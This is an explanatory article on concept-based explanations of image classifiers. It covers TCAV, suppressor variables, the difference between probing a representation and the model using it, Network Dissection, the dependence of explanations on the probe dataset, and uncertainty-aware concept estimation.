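# How concept-based explanations decide which features are relevant to a class

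## What a class-level explanation consists of, and what "relevant" can mean

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Its methods take a trained classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and describe why it assigns inputs to a class in terms of concepts, which are features that a person can recognise and name. If an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra" from its pixel values, a concept-based explanation might list stripes, hooves and grassland, with a score for each. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the most widely used of these methods, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), and tried it on classifiers of ordinary photographs and on a model that grades diabetic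 retinopathy, an eye disease, from images of the retina.

Two methods can produce different lists of relevant concepts for the same model without either list being wrong. The methods define "relevant" differently and run the model on different data.

### From a photograph to a logit

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. For each input, every layer computes a vector of numbers called activations. Kim and colleagues split the network at a chosen layer into two functions. The first maps the input to its activations at that layer, and the second maps those activations to a raw score, called a logit, for a given class. The network then converts the logits of all classes into probabilities and predicts the class with the highest logit.

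The gradient of the zebra logit with respect to a layer's activations is a vector with one entry per activation. Each entry is the rate at which the logit would change if that activation alone increased by a tiny amount. The gradient describes the logit's response only near the input used to compute it. On a different zebra photograph, the same activation may have a larger effect, no effect, or an effect of the opposite sign.

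Many methods represent a concept as a direction in activation space. For the concept "striped", this is a vector along which striped images lie further out than other images. Multiplying the gradient by this vector entry by entry and adding the products gives the rate at which the zebra logit rises as the activations move towards "striped". A direction estimated from examples with and without the concept is called a concept activation vector (CAV). These methods assume that a single direction is enough to represent a concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention findings that some concepts fit a curved surface in activation space better than a straight line.

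### One photograph or a whole class

An older way to explain an image classifier is the saliency map, a heatmap laid over a single photograph. In its basic form, it colours each pixel by the size of the logit's derivative with respect to that pixel. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that such a map shows which region is influential but not what the model has detected there. A bright patch on a zebra's flank could mean that the model detected the stripes, the black and white colouring, or the outline of the animal.

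Kim and colleagues point out two further limits. Each map covers only one picture, so anyone who wants to understand the class has to examine the maps one at a time. In their example, the ears are brighter in the map of one cat photograph than in the map of another, and it is unclear what this implies about the importance of ears for the class "cat". Users also can't use a map to test a concept they choose themselves.

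A class-level explanation gives one number per concept, computed over many inputs of the class. Researchers call explanations of a single input local and explanations of general model behaviour global. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) notes that global techniques can also apply to a subgroup of the data, such as a class. A single number can hide differences between inputs. For example, a concept that raises the logit on half the zebra images and lowers it on the other half can score near zero.

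Researchers can either name concepts beforehand ("striped") and collect examples of them, as in TCAV, or use an algorithm to extract recurring patterns from the activations and look for names afterwards. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, takes the second approach. It learns patterns from a model's activations, gives each a human-readable label, and estimates how much each one matters to the predictions. Concepts named beforehand have a fixed meaning, but they are limited to what somebody thought to test. Extraction can find features that nobody suspected, though some may be hard to name. Barez and colleagues similarly note that, for models built around concepts, a predefined set is suitable when the features of interest are known, while discovery is better for finding unknown failures.

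### The three sets of data

A test of a named concept needs three sets of inputs. The concept examples, such as photographs of striped objects, show the feature. The reference examples provide a contrast, and may be random photographs or pictures of rival concepts such as dotted and meshed textures. The method computes its score over the class examples, which here are photographs of zebras. Concept examples need not come from the model's training data. Kim and colleagues present this as an advantage, because an analyst can then test a concept that the model's developers never labelled.

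Extraction methods run the model on a general set of images instead of on concept and reference examples, and they use class examples to score the extracted directions. The probe dataset is all the data that a trained model processes to produce an explanation.

Each choice of data affects a different part of the result, while the model stays the same. The concept and reference examples together determine the direction that represents "striped". Contrasting stripes with random photographs may yield a direction that also covers "textured", while contrasting them with dots and meshes isolates what is specific to stripes. The class examples determine where the method evaluates the logit's response.

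### Five senses of "relevant"

The sentence "stripes are relevant to zebra" has at least five readings.

Saying that stripes are relevant to the class "zebra" may mean that they appear more often in pictures of zebras than in pictures of other things, so knowing whether an image contains stripes helps predict its label. This is association, a statistical dependence between feature and class in a dataset, and one can measure it without a model.

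A layer encodes stripes if a second, usually simple, classifier can use that layer's activations alone to tell striped from unstriped images that it did not see in training. This classifier, often called a probe, does not use the zebra logit. Kim and colleagues used the accuracy of their concept classifiers in this way and found that colours were easy to recover at every layer, while accuracy for more abstract concepts such as objects and people rose towards the later layers.

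Relevance can also mean the sensitivity of the class logit to a concept. The zebra logit is sensitive to stripes at a given input if a small step along the stripe direction changes the logit, and the TCAV score is the share of class examples on which such a step raises it. The calculation does not measure whether the input contains stripes, so a logit might well be sensitive to a polka-dot direction even if zebra photographs do not vary along it.

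A feature's contribution is the part of the logit that it accounts for on actual inputs. In a linear model, this is the feature's weight times its value, so even a feature with a large weight contributes nothing to an image in which its value is zero. In a nonlinear network, there is no unique way to divide a logit among features, so a method has to adopt a rule for it.

The last sense of "relevant" is causal effect, which is measured by changing the feature, running the model again and comparing the predictions. The change can be made to the photograph, the activations or the scene being photographed, and these changes may have different effects.

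### A small model in which the senses come apart

The five readings often give the same answer, which is one reason people switch between them without noticing. They can differ even in a model with only two inputs.

Let the class be s = +1 (zebra) or s = −1 (anything else), each equally common. Let d be a disturbance that also takes the values +1 and −1 equally often and is independent of the class. The model receives two features:

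x1 = s + d  
x2 = d

The model computes the logit x1 − x2, which equals s, so it is always right. For example, x1 might measure the contrast of stripe-like edges, which bright light also increases, while x2 measures only the light. Subtracting x2 from x1 removes the effect of the light and leaves only that of the stripes.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a brain-imaging example with two measurement channels. The first contains a brain signal overlaid by a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the second contains only the distractor. The best linear classifier gives the channels weights of 1 and −1. A researcher who takes the size of a weight as evidence that a channel contains the signal would wrongly conclude that the second channel does. The paper shows why this matters by describing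 a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut.

The table applies the five senses of "relevant" to the two features. It treats (x1, x2) as the activations and uses the class s = +1 for the senses that need a class.

| Sense | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Association | mean +1 in the class, −1 outside it | mean 0 in both |
| Encoding | fully recoverable | fully recoverable |
| Sensitivity of the logit | +1 on every input | −1 on every input |
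| Contribution to the logit | 2 or 0, on average 1 | −1 or +1, on average 0 |
| Effect of setting the feature to 0 | logit becomes −d, accuracy falls to chance | logit becomes s + d, which is 0 on half the inputs |

If a relevant feature is one that marks the class, x2 is not relevant, because x2 alone predicts s no better than chance. By the gradient, x2 is exactly as relevant as x1, with the opposite sign. A TCAV-style score would be 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, and a reader could easily take the 0 to mean that bright light is evidence against zebra, although it is equally common in both classes. The average contribution of x2 is zero, but x2 shifts the logit by one unit on every input. Without x2, the model cannot classify half the inputs, and guessing at random on those lowers its accuracy from 100% to 75%.

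Even if "relevant" means having a causal effect, whether x2 is relevant depends on the intervention. Setting x2 to 0 while holding x1 fixed damages the prediction. But changing the light in the scene changes x1 and x2 by the same amount, so the logit stays the same. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) discuss a near-identical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* and conclude that it calls into question the notion of a model "using" a feature.

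A feature like x2 is a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the class, but it is related to a feature that has one, and the model can use it to remove noise from that other feature. Suppressors also occur outside artificial examples. In the 2024 paper, Haufe and colleagues note that a disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but a good model will still correct for age because normal blood pressure changes with it. For image classification, they suggest lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the animal as possible suppressors. A suppressor can also get the larger weight. In a second example from the neuroimaging paper, the uninformative channel correlates with the class at 0.04 and the informative one at 0.83, yet the optimal classifier puts twice as much weight on the uninformative channel and so reaches a correlation of 0.92.

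### Whether crediting a suppressor is an error

A later paper, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), derives analytically which explanation methods give credit to such features in a two-feature problem where the strength of the shared noise can vary. Whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, the gradient, pixel flipping (which removes a feature and records the loss of performance) and permutation importance (which shuffles the feature's values among the inputs) all give the suppressor a nonzero score. Likewise, in the small model above, setting x2 to zero raises the mean squared error of the logit from 0 to 1, and shuffling its values raises it to 2.

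One of the measures they studied, the activation pattern that the 2013 paper proposed as a remedy, gives the suppressor a score of zero. It consists of the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which in the small model is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

Whether the activation pattern or the gradient is right depends on what "relevant" means. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class, a definition they call tentative. An earlier paper, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target. x2 is relevant in the first sense, and an engineer who deleted it because of its zero covariance would break a perfect model. Its weight of −1 is also faithful in the usual sense, since it matches what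 the model computes. The error is to infer that a feature is a sign of the class because the model gives it weight.

Haufe and colleagues (2024) discuss a hiring model that gives a large weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using the attribute to predict performance at work, or it may be subtracting the attribute's influence from another feature, which makes the output less dependent on sex. The weight is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the features relate to one another in the data. A regulator, a physician and a developer who wants to remove unused inputs have different questions about such a model, and Haufe and colleagues argue that no current method answers all of them.

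The same paper states that concept-based explanations share these limitations, although its proofs concern methods that score individual input features. There is direct evidence for CAVs. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, observe that a CAV is ordinarily the weight vector of a linear classifier, so it too can pick up distractors. If s is the concept in the small model, a linear support vector machine (a classifier that finds the widest gap between two groups) trained to detect it gives the direction (1, −1), which runs as far along the light reading as along the contrast reading. Subtracting the average of the examples without the concept from the average of those with it gives a direction along x1 only. The two directions are 45 degrees apart, although both come from the same examples. In tests on three image datasets where the experimenters controlled the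 concept and therefore knew its true direction, the difference of averages was closer to that direction than the classifier weights were at every convolutional layer of VGG16, a standard image network. The classifier weights separated the examples better, as they were optimised to do.

### The same model with other class examples

The small model also shows how much the answer depends on the probe dataset. Suppose all the zebra photographs used as class examples were taken in bright light, so that d = +1 whenever s = +1, while the other photographs remain mixed. The model still computes x1 − x2.

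Now x2 is associated with the zebra class, with a mean of 1 inside the class and 0 outside it. Its contribution to the zebra logit, which used to average 0, is now −1 on every zebra photograph. Setting x2 to zero used to leave the classification of some zebras undecided, but now it raises the logit from 1 to 2. Only the sensitivity is unchanged, because the model is linear. In a deep network, the gradient varies from input to input, so a different set of class examples can change the sensitivity too.

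### Encoding and use

Encoding is the easiest of the five senses to mistake for another, because a successful probe seems to show that the network learned the feature for a purpose, even when the network does not use it. Suppose the small model has a third input, x3, which is a coin toss that the model multiplies by zero. Anyone with access to the activations can read off x3 without error, but the logit is not sensitive to x3, receives no contribution from it, and does not change when x3 changes.

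Trained networks contain features of this sort. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained the models on about 70,000 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. For comparison, they trained separate copies on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then trained a probe to recover the tense of new sentences from each model's internal representation; guessing would be right 50% of the time. With one architecture, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy for the model trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% for the ordinary one. Across all four architectures, the gap was never more than two percentage points. The past-tense models also did slightly better than the others on past-tense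 test pairs, so they were not missing anything they needed.

Much of the tense information came from outside the task. The models began with word vectors already trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started ordinary models of the same architecture from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance.

The rules that sorted sentences by tense agreed with the reference labels in only about 89% of cases, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the experiment's control set. A further experiment with synthetic data answers most of this worry, because the probes recovered a property well above chance even though it was pure noise with respect to the task. Both the models and the data were text, and the models were small and of a kind no longer used, so extending the result to image classifiers is an inference, though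 nothing in the argument is specific to text.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), a study of the language model BERT, describes encoding a feature as necessary but not sufficient for using it. It is necessary because later layers cannot use information missing from the representation they receive. A failed probe is therefore some evidence against use, provided that the probe was powerful enough to find the feature, but a successful probe does not show whether the model uses it. Amnesic probing, a technique from 2021, tests for use by erasing the feature from the activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes. According to the summary in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), the technique's inventors found no correlation between how well a probe recovers a property and how much the property matters to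 the task.

TCAV is designed to separate encoding from use. According to Schnoor and colleagues, the accuracy of the concept classifier shows whether the network encodes a concept, and the sensitivity of the logit shows whether the network uses it for the prediction. The claim about use is too strong if "used" means that the concept is a sign of the class, as x2 shows. Barez and colleagues more cautiously hold that CAVs and similar probes do not in general provide causal evidence about a concept's role, though they remain useful for auditing and for finding where in a network to look.

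### The claim of insight

The case for these methods depends on what people can do with the results. Kim and colleagues claim that CAVs give insight into a classifier's predictions. Their first findings, that red matters for fire engines and stripes matter for zebras, are easy to accept. Other findings were more troubling, such as the relevance of the concept "female" to the class "apron", which they interpreted as a bias in the network.

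In the small model, the list "x1: +1, x2: −1" completely and correctly describes the computation. A reader who also knows that x2 is the noise in x1 understands the model fully, but a reader who takes the list to be a zebra's visible features is wrong about x2. The claim that a list of relevant features gives insight into a model is therefore a claim about the reader as well as the network. The list should help people tell what the model responds to and predict how it will treat inputs they have not seen.

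## Choosing labelled images to name the features

Concept-based explanations can take their feature names from a collection of images in which people have already labelled things such as beds, dogs and ice rinks. A researcher runs the trained classifier on these images and looks for labels that match its behaviour. Network Dissection matches labels to single units inside the network, while a sparse linear model matches them to the classifier's output. Both methods can return only names that are in the collection, and they can return different names when the collection changes.

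### Network Dissection

Image classifiers commonly contain convolutional layers, made up of units that each compute one activation for every position on a coarse grid laid over the image. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compare the area where a unit is most active with the areas that people have labelled. They take the labels from Broden, a dataset they assembled from several existing collections, including ADE20k and Pascal. Broden covers colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, and most of its labels mark individual pixels.

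The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on every image and record the activations of unit k at all positions.
2. Set a threshold T_k that the activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labels and count a pixel as active if its value is at least T_k.
4. For every concept c, compare the active pixels M_k(x) with the labelled pixels L_c(x), using the intersection over union (IoU), summed over the images x:

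IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as c. Otherwise, an image that nobody had annotated for textures would count against every texture. A unit counts as a detector of c if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the label with the highest IoU.

Suppose the images contain one million pixels, and 5,000 of them are above the threshold for some unit, making them active. People have marked 8,000 pixels as "pool table", and 1,000 of these are active. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000 / 12,000 ≈ 0.083 and the unit counts as a pool-table detector. Yet four fifths of its active pixels lie outside pool tables, and seven eighths of the pool-table pixels are inactive.

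The fixed share of active pixels also limits which labels a unit can get. If sky covers 200,000 of the million pixels, a unit whose 5,000 active pixels all fall on sky has an IoU of 5,000/200,000 = 0.025. It would fail the test for "sky" even though it responds strongly to nothing else.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. A stable ranking is enough for comparing networks, but it doesn't show that a particular unit's label is right.

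Two of their experiments tested the labels more directly. In the first, they replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of those units, which preserve all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so random directions in the layer would not have produced most of the labels. In the second, they asked online workers whether each label described the image patches that most activated its unit. At the last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. At the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

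A label from Network Dissection is a claim about what one unit encodes. It does not show how removing the unit would change the predictions, as the 2023 critique points out. To describe a class, an analyst must also choose which units to include. In many networks, the class's logit is a weighted sum of the units in the layer before it, so the analyst can list the labels of the units with the largest weights for that class.

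### A linear model of the classifier's output

A simpler procedure ignores the inside of the network. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, use it as a baseline. For each image in the probe dataset, they record which concepts people have labelled as present and which class the classifier predicts. They then fit a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's decision from the labels. For a given class, the model computes a score

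score(x) = b + Σ w_c · y_c(x)

where y_c(x) is 1 if concept c is present in image x and 0 if it is absent. The fit minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to Σ |w_c|. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and the concepts with nonzero weights form the explanation.

One such explanation, for the class "bedroom", has 37 concepts, including bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5), sky (+1.3), sofa (−1.3) and television (−0.9). An image with only a bed scores 4.2 plus the constant b. An image of a studio flat with a bed, sofa, coffee table and television scores 0.5 plus b.

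Sky is an odd feature for a bedroom, so its weight may reflect something unlabelled that tends to appear with sky in these images, or it may correct for another label, like the suppressor variable in the previous section. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it only measures the association between human labels and the classifier's decisions within one set of images, without using the network's activations.

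### One classifier and two sets of images

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the explanation depends on the labelled images. They used one ResNet18 classifier, trained on Places365 to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both of which label objects and parts. The table shows the concepts with the largest coefficients in the linear model for five of the ten classes they picked at random.

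| Scene class | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |
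| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | mic, book, paper |

The two lists share no concepts for the hockey arena and the legislative chamber. They share one or two for each of the other eight classes, often the most obvious ones, such as bed for the bedroom and tree for the tree farm. Someone who saw only the Pascal list might conclude that the classifier relies partly on dogs to recognise corn fields.

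Network Dissection was similarly unstable. In the layer before the logits, 123 units passed the 0.04 cut-off on both datasets. The main text reports that 60 of them received very different labels, while the appendix gives 69, so the number depends on which labels one considers similar. Unit 239 was labelled a pool-table detector on ADE20k (IoU 0.069) and a horse detector on Pascal (0.171). Unit 384's label changed from "washer" to "bicycle". Some other labels differed only in wording, such as "autobus" and "bus".

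For the third comparison, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed two concept activation vectors (CAVs) for each of 32 concepts, one from each dataset, and measured the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The mean cosine is 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table, both of which correspond to an angle of about 85 degrees. The layer had 512 units, and the cosine of two random directions in a layer that size usually lies between −0.09 and 0.09, so on average the two vectors for the same concept were hardly more alike than random ones.

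Both sets of vectors nevertheless recognised their concepts well. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. The mean AUC was 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal. For "rock", the AUCs were 92.6% and 82.8%, although the cosine between its two vectors was −0.024.

The experiment covers one classifier and one pair of datasets. It also does not separate the effect of using different kinds of images from sampling noise, since two random halves of ADE20k would also give somewhat different lists.

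### Why the names change

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the two datasets contain different things. They did not test this by changing one factor at a time, but several causes are likely given how the procedures work.

A dataset may have few or no labels for a concept. Unit 47, for example, scores 0.135 for "pool table" on ADE20k but only 0.002 on Pascal, and unit 239 scores 0.0 on Pascal, which suggests that Pascal has hardly any labelled pool tables. The threshold rule makes each unit active at 0.5% of positions even if the dataset lacks whatever the unit responds to most. The unit is then active on whatever it responds to next most strongly, and it gets a new label.

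Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether the relabelled units might respond to several concepts. They rejected this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units exceeded an IoU of 0.04 for both of their labels. The check is weak for rare concepts. If horses covered 0.01% of the pixels in ADE20k, even a unit that was active on all of those pixels could not exceed an IoU of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Unit 239's score of 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20k would then be more than half of the maximum.

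Base rates, meaning the share of images that contain a concept, also matter. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Fitting the linear model uses 60% of each dataset, which includes roughly 730 images with dogs from Pascal and 60 from ADE20k. Because of the penalty, a concept gets a nonzero weight only if it reduces the total prediction error by enough, and a concept that appears in only 60 images can't reduce it much. But base rates can't be the whole explanation. Chairs are about equally common in the two datasets (16.7% in ADE20k and 13.5% in Pascal), yet only the ADE20k list for the legislative chamber includes them.

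The remaining differences are in which objects appear together. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, whereas ADE20k shows whole bedrooms. Pascal's tree farm pictures also include people, unlike ADE20k's. A regression on such images gives weight to whatever appears with the scene.

Co-occurrence affects CAVs as well. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that a classifier trained to detect a concept may instead learn correlated features, or a mixture of the concept and those features, and still classify accurately. A high AUC is therefore not enough to show that the vector represents the intended concept.

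Two datasets can give different vectors even when they show the same concept. In the small model of the previous section, a classifier trained to detect stripes gave the direction (1, −1), because it had to subtract the light. If the light is the same in every image, the activation that measures it carries no information, and a classifier with the usual penalty on large weights gives (1, 0). The two directions are 45 degrees apart, although the network and the concept are the same. Some of the low cosines may come from differences in how much the background varies, rather than from differences in how the rocks look.

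### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining the class "bedroom" by the concept "bed" suggests that the network detects the bed and then uses it to recognise the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is implausible if beds are harder to detect than bedrooms. To compare how hard each is to detect, they trained a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs.

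They scored both concepts and classes by average precision, which is 100% when every image with the concept ranks above every image without it. They normalised the scores as if each concept and class made up 1/365 of the images, because rare concepts otherwise get lower scores. The median was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was larger on a dataset of bird photographs, with 2.3% for concepts such as the colour of a body part and 65.9% for the species.

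Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether classes depend only on the few concepts that are easy to learn. They used interpretable basis decomposition, which writes the classifier's weights for a class as a sum of concept directions plus a remainder. For each of ten random classes, they took the five concepts with the largest coefficients. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from toilet (39.9%) down to screen door (9.6%). "Pasture" scored 19.2%. Its top concept, cow, scored 63.7%, but field scored only 6.8%.

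The paper concludes that a concept must be easy to learn to be part of a correct explanation, but that being easy to learn is not enough. There are two reasons to doubt that being easy to learn is strictly necessary.

First, the comparison favours the classes. Places365 has 1.6 million images, or about 4,400 per class, and training adjusted the entire network to tell the classes apart. For the concept classifiers, training adjusted only one linear layer, and some concepts had little more than ten positive images. Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated the test with features from a network trained on Places365 and found no significant difference, so the choice of ImageNet features does not explain the result, but the shortage of examples may.

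The other reason is that a network can combine several unreliable feature detections into a more reliable prediction. Suppose a class has nine typical features, and the network detects each of them correctly only 70% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote over the nine is right 90% of the time. The network then recognises the class much more reliably than any single feature, even though its prediction depends entirely on those features.

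A low learnability score is therefore a reason to doubt a concept's role in the explanation, but it doesn't rule that role out. If "screen door" can't be predicted accurately from the features, its coefficient in the explanation may well reflect something else common in bathrooms. An analyst can drop such concepts, as Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend, but "bathroom" and "kitchen" would then lose all five of their top concepts. The analyst can instead keep them as hypotheses and test them by changing the feature and observing the prediction.

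### Matching the probe data to the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues also recommend a probe dataset whose distribution is close to that of the training data. They propose measuring this closeness, without concept labels, by replacing the classifier's last layer and training only the new layer on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The original last layer would reproduce them perfectly, so any shortfall indicates how much information about the classifier's decisions is missing from the probe images.

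The new layer matched 63.7% of the scene classifier's original predictions with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. For a classifier of bird species, with probe images from the same source as the training images, the figure was 89.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat each figure as an upper bound on the share of a model's behaviour that an explanation from that dataset can capture. By this measure ADE20k is the better choice for the scene classifier, although about a quarter of the predictions still differ.

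Few large datasets have concept labels, so there is often little choice. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their advice is hard to follow until more such datasets exist.

Matching also has a drawback, because the probe images then contain the same coincidental correlations as the training images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the hypothetical example of a chest X-ray model with a unit that supposedly detects lung opacity but actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If the training data come mostly from that hospital, and its patients are more often ill, the markings and the opacity appear together. They would also appear together in a matched probe dataset, so the label "lung opacity" would score well. Only images from another hospital, where opacity occurs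 without the markings, would reveal the mistake.

The right probe dataset depends on what the analyst wants to know. Probe images that match the training data are suited to describing how the model decides on the inputs it was built for. To predict how the model will behave on other inputs, the analyst needs images in which the suspected features appear separately. If the two datasets give different explanations, the difference is useful because it points to features that appeared together too often in the training data to be told apart.

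### Labels from vision-language models

If labelled datasets are scarce, a second model can supply the labels. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, maps images and phrases into the same vector space, so the similarity between an image and the phrase "ice rink" can serve as a score for that concept. An analyst can then use any images, including the training images, and any list of words.

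Both procedures from the start of this section have versions that use CLIP's scores in place of human labels. CLIP-Dissect names units by comparing their activations with these scores, and other methods fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from them.

Yan and colleagues compared the stability of Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They made 100 new datasets by sampling the probe images with replacement, repeated the labelling on each, and counted how often each label came up. Network Dissection was more stable, and they suggest this may be because it uses the location of objects within the image. CLIP-Dissect found some concepts that Network Dissection missed, but it also produced abstract labels such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", which are hard to connect to anything visible.

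This test resamples a single probe dataset, so a unit could receive the label "horse" in all 100 samples from Pascal and still be a pool-table detector on ADE20k. The guarantee that Yan and colleagues derive for their method also assumes that the correct concept is among the candidates, which is false when the dataset has no label for it.

In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) did compare datasets, again using ADE20k and Pascal. They explained a ResNet-18 scene classifier with about 730 concepts and ranked the concepts for each of 50 scenes on a scale from 0 to 1. They then averaged how far the more important concepts moved when the dataset changed. For comparison, a concept at the top of one list would move by 0.5 on average if the other list were in random order.

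The average movement was 0.41 both for a linear model on human labels and for TCAV. It was 0.32 and 0.33 for two methods that used CLIP's scores. Labels from CLIP thus reduced the dependence on the dataset but left most of it, which makes sense because they don't change which objects appear together in the images. The CLIP-based lists also contained obvious mistakes, such as "elevator" for a tree farm and "towel rack" for a coast.

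The meaning of a concept now also depends on CLIP's training data. If CLIP gives any picture of a beach a high score for "sea", "sea" in the explanation means something closer to "beach". Piratla and colleagues expect the approach to be less useful in specialised fields where models like CLIP are still being developed.

### Estimates that allow for uncertainty

Part of the disagreement between datasets is sampling error, and its size depends on how rare the concept is. Suppose the similarity between a unit and a concept is measured by the AUC. Yan and colleagues give a bound on the difference between the value in a sample of n images and the true value. With probability 1 − δ, the difference is at most

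√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

where ρ is the share of images that contain the concept. For "dog", with δ = 0.05, this gives 0.04 on Pascal and 0.14 on ADE20k, even though ADE20k has almost twice as many images. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidate concepts requires a stricter bound that holds for all of them at once, and the values rise to 0.07 and 0.23. Margins of that size can easily change which label comes first.

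In simulations by Yan and colleagues, plain accuracy needed the fewest images to give a stable score, but it is nearly useless for rare concepts. If a unit perfectly detects a concept that occurs in 0.1% of images, removing half of the concept's labels lowers the unit's accuracy from 100% to only 99.95%, while its IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) turns this idea into two general tests. The similarity score of a correct concept should drop noticeably when some of its labels are removed, and also when the label is added to random images.

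Piratla and colleagues build the uncertainty into the explanation with a method called Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations (U-ACE). Ordinary linear models can give large weights to irrelevant concepts when the list of concepts is very long or is missing the relevant one. U-ACE addresses both problems.

The first weakness is that least squares can give very large weights to concepts that have almost nothing to do with the class. A small calculation based on their analysis shows this. Suppose the logit equals a feature u that is missing from the list of concepts, and the list contains two concepts, 0.02u + 0.98v and 0.01u + 0.99v, that consist almost entirely of an unrelated feature v. Least squares reproduces the logit exactly with weights of 99 and −98, because the v parts cancel and one unit of u remains.

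In the first of its two stages, U-ACE estimates how strongly each concept is present in each image and how uncertain that estimate is. Let cos θ be CLIP's similarity between the image and the name of the concept. Let cos α measure how well the best single direction in the classifier's own layer can reproduce CLIP's scores for that concept across the probe dataset. U-ACE uses cos θ · cos α as the estimated strength of the concept and sin θ · sin α as the error in that estimate. If the layer encodes the concept well, cos α is close to 1 and the error is close to 0.

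The second stage is a regression of the logit on these strengths, with a separate penalty for each concept that grows with its average error ε. For a single concept with strengths m_i and logits y_i, the estimated weight is

w = Σ m_i y_i / (Σ m_i² + κε²)

where κ is a constant fitted to the data. Suppose both sums equal 4, so that the data alone would give a weight of 1. If the penalty term κε² is 0.1, the weight is 0.98. If it is 12, the weight falls to 0.25. Concepts that the layer does not encode, or that CLIP cannot match to it, therefore drop down the list.

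Piratla and colleagues added up to 50 irrelevant animal names to a list of twelve concepts for a classifier of cars and planes. U-ACE kept the original concepts near the top, while the other two CLIP-based methods ranked them lower as more names were added. In the comparison of ADE20k with Pascal, the important concepts moved by 0.19 with U-ACE, compared with 0.41 for both TCAV and the linear model on human labels.

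A method that gave every concept the same score would be perfectly stable, so Piratla and colleagues also compared the rankings with those of the linear model that uses human labels from the same dataset. U-ACE came closest, with an average difference of 0.09 on ADE20k and 0.11 on Pascal. However, that linear model is the unstable baseline, which lists dogs as relevant to corn fields on one dataset and not on the other. Close agreement with it shows that U-ACE can do without human labels, but not that the concepts are the ones the classifier uses.

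A test on ImageNet comes closer to that. Piratla and colleagues chose 40 classes for which earlier researchers had found that classifiers depend on an incidental feature, such as a door for the class "doormat". They gave each method 2,020 candidate words. U-ACE ranked the known feature among its top 10 concepts for 25 classes and among its top 50 for 36, compared with 22 and 31 classes for the better of the other two methods. Fifty words is a long list to search, and most participants in a human study by Ramaswamy and colleagues preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts. The test also didn't measure how many of the other words on the list were wrong.

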